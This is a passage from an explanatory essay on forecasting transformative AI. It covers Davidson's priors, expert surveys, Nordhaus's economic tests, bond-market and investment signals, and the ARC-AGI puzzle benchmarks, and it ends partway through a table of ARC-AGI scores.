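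Davidson compares AGI with technologies that scientific fields deliberately set out to build and with inventions that transformed work and society. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that he also uses famous mathematical conjectures. He lists 11 examples of the deliberate technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, its first-trial probability would be about 1/76, well above his central estimate. But the list leaves out failures, which have no completion time, and AGI may be harder than the typical item on it. Davidson considers all his comparisons fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

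### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is an odd unit of research effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1957. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so he expected unusually many trials in the years after 2020. Each doubling of computation is about 70 trials.

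This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% when he counts calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. He gave each of the three methods a starting weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He also put some weight on starting the count in 2000, roughly when enough computing power to match a brain became affordable. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

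Davidson's low-end estimates of the probability of AGI are 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100. For these, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out the computation method and assumes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high-end estimates are 18% and 35%, for which he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and puts most of the weight on a start in 2000. He says he set the weights by intuition.

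Including researchers and computation doubles the estimate for 2036 but barely changes the estimate for 2100. This is because most of the extra trials come early, while inputs are growing fast, and the allowance for impossibility limits the later estimate. Epoch AI's summary gives about 11% by 2050, which is more than half the estimate for 2100.

Computation has since grown at least as much as this reasoning supposed. The training estimates given earlier imply an increase of about 5,000-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, or about 850 trials if each 1% increase counts as one. If all of them failed, a forecaster who used only this method should now be less optimistic about each further trial. Many forecasters have instead become more optimistic because they also consider what the new systems can do. Davidson deliberately left that evidence out and listed the omission as a weakness.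 In 2021 he thought it made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but by 2026 it might make them too low.

Researchers also no longer agree that every trial has failed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The survey used a looser definition than Davidson's, requiring a system to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The sample is too small to show what the whole field thinks, but the method's main evidence is that AGI does not yet exist, so it needs a definition strict enough to settle whether that is true.

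### The trouble with a "first trial"

The most important input to the calculation is the chance that the first trial would succeed, which is hard to interpret. Taken literally, that chance was practically zero in 1956, given the computers of the time. It is also unclear whether to count trials from 1956, from the first digital computers in the 1940s, or from the much older ambition to automate work. If the count began in antiquity, a constant yearly chance would make ancient Athens as likely to produce AGI in a given year as a modern laboratory. To allow for early starting dates, Davidson gives less weight to years when the population was small or the economy grew slowly.

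He replies that the trials don't have to be real. The formula can instead describe uncertainty about the total effort AGI will require, and b is then the number of years within which someone in 1956 should have given even odds of success. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds within 299 years. The choice of unit also matters little if the forecaster sets the probability for a period, such as 10% for the first 20 years, and calculates the first-trial probability from that.

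Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models give much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they agree with his simpler model to within a factor of two. By then researchers might have completed all the steps except the last, and the model contains no information about how many remain.

His reply makes the formula coherent but doesn't supply evidence for b. In his central case, 299 imaginary failures outweigh 64 real ones, and someone who prefers a 7% or 33% probability of AGI by 2100 to 18% can choose another value of b without contradicting anything that has happened since 1956. People can use the formula to identify the assumption behind a confident forecast, and then argue about whether AGI ever looked like a 1,500-year project.

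### Extrapolating from progress so far

Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, had earlier tried to use the evidence that Davidson excluded. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI and considered how far that specialty had come in twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that it had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed.

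At 10% per twenty years, the remaining 90% takes another 180 years, and at 5% the remaining 95% takes another 380. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries", if progress continued at the same rate.

Over the next five years he asked experts in other subfields the same question at conferences and private events. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to define a field around whatever turned out to work. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI, collects the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column below extends each answer at a constant pace from the year the expert gave it.

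| Subfield | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |
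| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Experts in closely related areas gave very different answers. Faltings thought computers had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) twenty years before he was asked. Kautz thought they had been at human level twenty years before and had since passed it, while Rossi thought constraint reasoning had covered a tenth of the distance to human level and was slowing down. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "human level", since a person may be very bad at working out a large timetable but good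 at recognising which conditions matter.

#### The reanalysis

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses these answers to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. It assumes that progress continues at its past average rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Under these assumptions, Hanson's data imply that it will arrive in 2392, 372 years after 2020.

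AI Impacts had also put a similar question to machine learning researchers in a larger survey in 2016. Each researcher estimated how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it. The result depends heavily on whose answers are included:

| Answers included | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
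| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| Everyone (107 people) | 36 | 2056 |
| Those about machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Less than 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson suggested that the difference might come from experience, since he asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. Limiting the 2016 survey to people with that much experience removes much of the difference, but leaves only eight respondents.

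Acceleration could explain why experienced researchers give later dates. Suppose, hypothetically, that a field covers 2% of the distance to its goal in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A researcher who saw all twenty years reports 10% and extrapolates to 180 more years. A colleague who arrived for the last five saw the field cover about 8% of the distance left when they arrived, and extrapolates to about 56 more years. Both describe the same history accurately. The newcomer's forecast is better if the faster pace lasts, and the veteran's may be better if the faster pace was temporary. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

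In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating. Of Hanson's respondents through 2014, only Dollar reported acceleration. In 2015 and 2016, Kautz, Legault and David Kelley, an expert in big data analysis, also reported it. All three said it had begun within the previous five years, so a twenty-year average mostly hides it.

The answers are also inconsistent. Estimates from researchers who described machine learning as a whole imply human-level performance in 2052, while estimates from those who described narrow subfields imply 2064. The whole field should not reach human level before its subfields do. The respondents probably had different ideas of the full distance to human-level performance.

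#### The subfields in 2026

Natural language processing has advanced much faster than Hanson's method predicted. Cardie's answer of 20% progress in twenty years amounts to one percentage point a year, and at that rate the field would be about a third of the way to human level in 2026. By Kautz's answer, it would be 15% of the way.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most of these tasks at least 88% of the time by 2030. The study included only tasks suited to language models, and its forecast requires only minimally sufficient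 quality, so AI's language ability is not necessarily at human level. A success rate also doesn't measure what share of Hanson's distance the field has covered. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the dates for reaching human level implied by Cardie's answer (almost 2100) and Kautz's (2196).

Computer-assisted training and understandable explanation, two of the slowest fields in Hanson's table, depend largely on language and have probably benefited from the same models. Robots are further behind. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a forecast on the site Metaculus that robots would not be able to do various household chores until mid-2032. That is still much sooner than Dollar's answer suggests, although chores such as loading a dishwasher may not require human-level grasping.

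Hanson's calculation depended on rates of progress staying the same, but the rate for language changed. It also treats the median subfield as the one that matters. One advanced subfield is not enough, since computers matched or beat people at constraint satisfaction for decades without transforming the economy. But a system that automates research might need excellent language and programming skills and very little robotic grasping, in which case the slow subfields could be centuries from human level without delaying transformative AI.

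### Asking for a date

AI Impacts also asks researchers directly when they expect advanced AI. In 2016, the median answer for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 40 years, or 2056. This happens to match the date from the same survey's progress estimates. When AI Impacts combines all the 2016 answers into one probability curve, it gets 2061 instead. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then choose how to combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

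The latest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 but based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives 2042 as the date for an even chance. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

From 2016 to 2024, researchers' expected date moved 19 years closer, whereas Davidson's formula gives a later date as years pass without AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, its median date was 2383 when counted from 2020, and six more years of failure delay it to 2395. Researchers can bring their forecasts forward when they see AI improve, even though AGI has not arrived. The formula can't do this because it records only success or failure.

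#### Every task and every occupation

The surveys also ask when all jobs could be automated, and the answers are decades later than those for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour applies the same standard to every occupation and requires only that such machines could be built, not that anyone adopts them.

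Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it should be possible to build machines for every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but survey respondents expect it much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a gap of 69 years between the two dates in the 2023 survey. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

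AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about high-level machine intelligence, so the gap doesn't prove that individuals contradicted themselves. When people hear "occupation", they may picture a surgeon or a judge, whose work involves trust and responsibility as well as a list of tasks. Or they may think about adoption despite the wording. The 2016 survey also produced distant dates for jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported medians of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

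The wording of a survey question can decide whether the answers support transformative AI by 2100. In the 2023 survey, the even-chance date was well before 2100 for the task question but after 2100 for the occupation question. The occupation date has since moved to 2098.

The sample has limits too. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less at such venues. These staff may know more about the newest systems, but they also have a financial interest in optimism, so it is unclear whether including more of them would improve the forecast.

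#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how quickly it will advance.

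One of the first questions offered three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slowest, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the fastest scenario a 23% chance.

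*A major flaw* objects that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress, and that the lack of a slower option could push respondents towards higher estimates. A researcher at the institute replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The critics had a stronger case about the 23%. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario may consider it much more or less likely than 23%, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists.

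## Tests on economic statistics

Unlike surveys of researchers' expectations, economic statistics record what has already happened. If advanced AI is going to speed up growth, some of these statistics should start to change before growth itself rises. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out which ones and checked them against American data. Nordhaus (2021) is a revised version with the same title. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, the bottom of the range that Cotra used to define transformative AI.

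### A model in which growth accelerates

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Nordhaus argues that this needn't make the whole economy grow faster, because production also takes labour, energy and materials, and people need physical goods such as food. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace those other things.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily companies replace labor with computing as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the price of computing falls by 10% relative to wages. If companies respond by using more than about 10% more computing per worker, the elasticity is above one, and computing makes up a growing share of their costs. If the increase is smaller, that share shrinks, however cheap computing becomes.

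Consumers can also substitute between goods. Nordhaus looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that the categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slows the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year. Even very flexible consumers could not cause a singularity in his model, because total growth could not exceed that of the fastest-improving sector.

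Production is different, because its output can be more capital. Nordhaus's model has one product and two inputs:

output = F(A × K, L)

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

K is the quantity of information capital, A is its quality and L is labour. The term α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and in competitive markets it equals capital's share of national income. A constant fraction s of output goes into new capital. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour:

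- Below one, capital's share falls to zero and output per person stops growing, however good the computers get.
- At exactly one, the share stays constant and so, eventually, does the growth rate.
- Above one, capital's share rises towards 100% and output becomes proportional to A × K.

In the last case capital produces more capital without needing workers. Ignoring depreciation, growth approaches

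growth of output = h + s × (output / capital)

where h is the yearly rate at which A improves. Output per unit of capital also grows at the rate h, so the growth rate never stops rising.

Nordhaus simulated this with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and a 10% improvement in capital each year. Growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wage growth does too, reaching 200% a year in year 80, because output grows fast enough to raise wages even as workers' share of it falls towards zero.

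With a constant elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labour, capital's share of income would take about 73 years to rise from 40% to 80% if effective capital per worker (A × K / L) grew by 13% a year (10% from better technology and 3% from more equipment). At this elasticity, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2. The ratio is two-thirds when capital's share is 40% and 4 when it is 80%. For this sixfold increase, effective capital per worker has to rise by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776.

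The American economy has not matched the simulation. With capital's share at 40%, a 10% yearly improvement in capital would by itself add four percentage points to growth. Nordhaus puts productivity growth from 2000 to 2014 at 1% a year, which would mean capital improved by 2.5% a year if all of that growth came through capital. Effective capital would then grow by about 5.5% a year instead of 13%, and the same rise would take about 167 years.

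### The six tests

The 2017 draft has six tests of whether the economy is on the accelerating path. Two of them use total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't account for.

| What the model requires | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and not reliably distinguishable from it | Ambiguous |
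| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly from 1960, then stayed nearly constant | Negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
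| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside the IT industry | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test answers an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss most of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate some output, such as mobile phones. But productivity growth outside IT did not speed up. It would have if businesses had been buying computers and software much better than the statistics showed, because their output would then have risen faster than their measured inputs could explain.

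This test can't detect benefits that consumers get for free. The inventor Ray Kurzweil cites such benefits to explain why growth has not followed his forecasts. In 2001 he argued that the American economy could already grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that from 2002 to 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during a recovery from recession. Kurzweil replies that a smartphone counts for a few hundred dollars in the statistics, though it far outperforms a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963.

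The published version has a somewhat different list of tests. Davidson counts seven, which cover most of the quantities above plus real wages and the price of capital. Five pointed away from explosive growth. The other two pointed towards it, but the trends were so slow that a simple extrapolation gives a date around 2100. Nordhaus also became a little more cautious, calling his conclusion tentative and offering the tests as a source of early warning.

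### From a share to a date

Both positive tests produce dates by extrapolation. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The share was around 40% in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 points a year, so it would reach 80% after 85 years, in 2100. He allows 20 years either way, depending on which years he uses to estimate the trend. (His summary table gives a slightly later date, 100 years from the time of writing.) That range looks narrow, because at the slower pace he found for the years since 1990, the rise would take about 200 years.

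Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, a press article about an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper, put information capital at 6 or 7% of the capital stock. To get from 7% to 80% in a century, that share would have to grow by about 2.5% a year. Nordhaus extrapolated the share's growth rate from 1960 to 2012 and found that it would take more than 100 years to reach 80%.

Nordhaus extrapolates capital's share of income in a straight line, although its rise speeds up in his own model. This makes his date too late, but by less than one might expect. In a rough run of the model with an elasticity of 1.25 and 10% yearly improvement, capital starts at 40% of income and three times yearly output, savings are 20% of output and depreciation is 5%. Capital's share rises by about 0.6 points a year in the first decade. A straight line through that decade reaches 80% after 64 years,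 while the model reaches it after 48. The same proportional correction would move Nordhaus's date from 2100 to about 2080.

In this run, growth is already about 9% a year two decades before it passes 20%. So if acceleration must be gradual, as it is in Nordhaus's model, growth of 2 or 3% a year is good evidence against explosive growth within twenty years.

A more serious problem is that the model holds the elasticity and the rate of improvement constant. Existing estimates are based mostly on machines that helped people work rather than replacing them entirely. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one on an aircraft doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. If AI systems became able to do whole jobs, the elasticity could rise within a few years, and a trend estimated from data up to 2014 would not show it.

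It is also possible that the last few tasks left to people limit total output. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, cheese sandwiches appear only as fast as that person works. Past automation may have left growth unchanged for this reason, and partial automation by AI could do the same.

Nordhaus's results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100. This seems about right, because productivity statistics from 2014 contain some information about the following two decades but very little about what people will invent in the 2060s.

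### Hanson's reading

Hanson, whose survey of AI subfields also implied a wait of centuries, reads the same results as refuting Nordhaus's model rather than as showing an economy slowly approaching a singularity. In *Failed Singularity Model* he notes that the best estimates have the wrong sign for four of Nordhaus's six predictions, and that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital are below one.

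If Hanson is right, the dates around 2100 are also unfounded. Capital's share matters in Nordhaus's model because a rising share means machines are replacing workers. But the share could rise for other reasons, and Nordhaus notes that some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors. Rising rents could push the share to 80% without making growth explode. Someone who accepts the four failures therefore can't use the other two tests as evidence for a singularity in 2100 or against an earlier one.

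Rejecting one model doesn't rule out the others. Hanson acknowledges this and asks whether anyone can find a simple singularity model that fits the data better. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a candidate that doesn't need Nordhaus's assumption about the elasticity. Its economy accumulates both data and capital. Either one alone produces only limited growth, but each makes the other more productive, and together they can make output infinite in a finite time. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that real economies work this way, but an elasticity below one would not be enough to rule the model out.

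### Twelve thousand years of growth

Nordhaus's longest productivity series starts in 1890. In 2020 David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve points to explosive growth around mid-century.

Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold increase took much less time than the first. Roodman's curve is a power law, in which the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before output would become infinite, a date Davidson gives as 2047. His figures imply that the growth rate in any year is roughly 1.9 divided by the number of years left until 2047. This gives 0.027% for 5000 BCE and 0.29% for 1400, close to the rates above. Growth would pass 30% a year in about 2041.

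The same formula gives growth of about 7% for 2021 and 9% for 2026, while actual growth has been around 3%. To adjust for this, Davidson kept the historical pattern of acceleration but started it from recent growth of about 3.5%, which delays the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years, to around 2080.

The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, which raised output, which fed more people. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this by comparing five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their populations at the time of separation. From about 1880, however, people in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

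AI systems that could do research might restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them. But Roodman's curve doesn't show whether anyone will build such systems. The older output figures are also very uncertain. Davidson mentions a longer analysis by Ben Garfinkel that, unlike Davidson's own, did not find clear acceleration before the industrial revolution.

The long record undermines the idea that growth is fixed at 2 or 3% a year. Forecasts based on the last century use better and more recent data, but forecasts based on twelve millennia include the times when the growth rate changed. Davidson gives weight to both and puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. Economists surveyed about growth to 2100 were far more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average,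 though the survey didn't mention AI or the longer record.

### The statistics in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker* now follows Nordhaus's indicators monthly. It keeps his tests on productivity, capital's share and information capital, and adds others such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab dropped the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because it could not get timely estimates.

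It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because an approaching singularity could raise or lower it. Nordhaus's own equations support that decision. When output is proportional to A × K, each machine produces more as A rises, so the ratio falls unless statisticians adjust the capital stock fully for quality. His negative result on this test may therefore be very weak evidence against an approaching singularity.

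On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
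| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; output per hour of work; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and its rating method supports that caution. For each indicator, researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulate what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% counts as mild. An indicator that keeps rising as it always has can therefore earn a strong rating, as both strong indicators did. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would give about 2.4 of the twelve indicators a mild or strong rating. Six received one, but several of the indicators measure closely related things.

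The ratings for output and productivity, where a transformation would eventually have to show up, are all neutral. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reaches a similar conclusion from other data. It describes the economy as in a "buildout phase", with investment booming and adoption spreading. Industries with more exposure to AI have faster productivity growth, but their lead over other industries has been fairly stable. A widening lead would be better evidence that AI was responsible.

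Soto and colleagues give several reasons why experiments on individual tasks find productivity gains that don't appear in national figures. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the company 10% more productive if the delay is somewhere else. Many firms that report using AI use it only a little, and with earlier technologies of this kind, measured gains came years after the investment. Flat productivity in 2026 is therefore roughly what we would expect whether or not a transformation was coming in the 2030s, so it should not change a forecast for that decade much.

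Only a large change in output figures could settle the question quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple trend model to American growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter at 5% would not. A rebound from a crisis could also produce 10% growth.

### What investment implies

Companies invest according to what they expect, so their spending may reveal their forecasts years before productivity changes. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports company forecasts that imply about $755 billion for 2026, and it estimates $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is equivalent to 2.4% of American output, compared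 with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter estimate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for this spending to break even. A single jump of that size would add five percentage points to total American output by 2030, spread over several years. This gain falls far short of a transformation, though it is much larger than estimates built up from individual tasks, such as Daron Acemoglu's figure of 0.7 points of productivity over ten years.

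The larger figures in their paper come from adding further jumps. For two years they set the chance of another jump at 50% a year, to represent maximum uncertainty. The most extreme scenario, which they call the singularity, adds 58 points to output by 2030 according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. Over four years these come to roughly 12% and 9% of extra growth a year, both below Nordhaus's 20%.

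Investment data therefore support the five-point estimate much better than the extreme one, but even the five-point estimate depends on the companies being right. Executives may overestimate demand, or invest mainly because they fear losing to a competitor. The spending shows that large companies expect AI to earn a lot of money by the end of the decade, but not that they expect it to transform the economy.

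### What interest rates can exclude

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that bond markets offer a more direct test. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone and make their savings worthless. Borrowers then have to offer them a higher return, so either belief should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which cites their paper, adds that AI should also raise rates by making capital more productive.

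In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus makes the opposite claim, that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. This seems inconsistent with his equations, in which the output from an additional unit of capital rises every year.

A worked example shows how sensitive the test is. Suppose people value equal proportional gains in income equally, and everyone shares in growth. Without transformative AI, incomes grow by 2% a year for ten years. With it, they grow by 2% for five years and then by 30% for five. The ten-year real interest rate rises by these amounts, depending on the probability that people give to the second outcome:

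- If they are certain of it, by about 12 percentage points.
- If they give it a 50% chance, by about 4.3 points.
- If they give it a 10% chance, by about 0.7 points.

The effect shrinks so fast because people price a safe bond mainly for the future where they stay relatively poor, since that is where it is most valuable to them. Similarly, in Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. The uncertainty instead raises the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, by about three percentage points.

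In July 2026 the Stanford lab described the ten-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range, and rated it as mild evidence. An earlier edition, *The Takeoff Tracker*, had rated it neutral. Government borrowing or central bank policy could explain an increase of that size. On the assumptions above, investors clearly do not think explosive growth within a few years is the most likely outcome, though they may well give it a 10% chance. Ten-year bond rates also provide no information about what happens after the mid-2030s.

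That conclusion is about what investors believe, and they may be wrong. Few of them have special knowledge of AI. Normally, traders who spot a wrong price can profit by betting against it, and their bets correct it. But a trader who expects transformative AI has to hold the bet for years while others disagree, and the winnings will be of little use if AI has by then made everyone rich or killed everyone. The usual reasons for trusting market prices are therefore weaker here than for a forecast of next year's inflation.

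## ARC-AGI, puzzles that people find easy

Growth figures and bond prices reflect AI only through what people do with it or expect of it. Researchers can also test the systems directly. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known test made up of tasks that ordinary people find easy. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he later co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

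### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or giving the system unlimited practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and would probably learn other things well too. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

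He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition also accounts for how much the new situations differ from the practice ones, since a system that only has to repeat what it practised has learned very little.

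A test of intelligence in this sense has to control for knowledge and practice. Chollet limited the knowledge to what people may have from birth, following a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. This knowledge covers basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. To limit practice, he gave each puzzle its own rule and only about three worked examples.

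Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line extends until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The solver, who isn't told the rule, gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, including choosing its size. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts.

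Chollet thought a machine that solved these puzzles as well as people do could probably learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this highly speculative and compared it to Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to broader progress in AI. He also acknowledged that nobody had checked whether puzzle scores predict performance at anything else.

### What ARC Prize infers from a failure

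OpenAI's o3 model achieved a breakthrough score on the first set in December 2024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He said people will know that AGI has arrived only when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under that definition, the best AI system is not AGI if it can't pick up a skill that ordinary people learn easily.

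The inference doesn't carry over to transformative AI. In the same paper, the foundation reports that the best models scored below 1% on the newest puzzles and writes that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. So it expected systems with this weakness to have very large effects.

The claim that people find these puzzles easy also needs some qualification. In 2019 Chollet had three people with high IQs try the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. For the second version, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the average tester solved only 60%. For the third, ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two finished it.

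That last filter is fairly loose. If each tester independently had a 30% chance of finishing a game, the game would still pass about 85% of the time. Many of the games are easier than that, since six or more testers finished them. But the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is about the testers as a group, and a typical tester would score much lower.

### Three versions and their scores

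| Version | Task | Human results | Best AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find one rule from a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% in 2020; 53.5% in the 2024 competition; 97.5% or more by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules in the same format | About 5 minutes per puzzle; average score 60% | About 3% in May 2025; 24% in the 2025 competition; above 90% in July 2026 |
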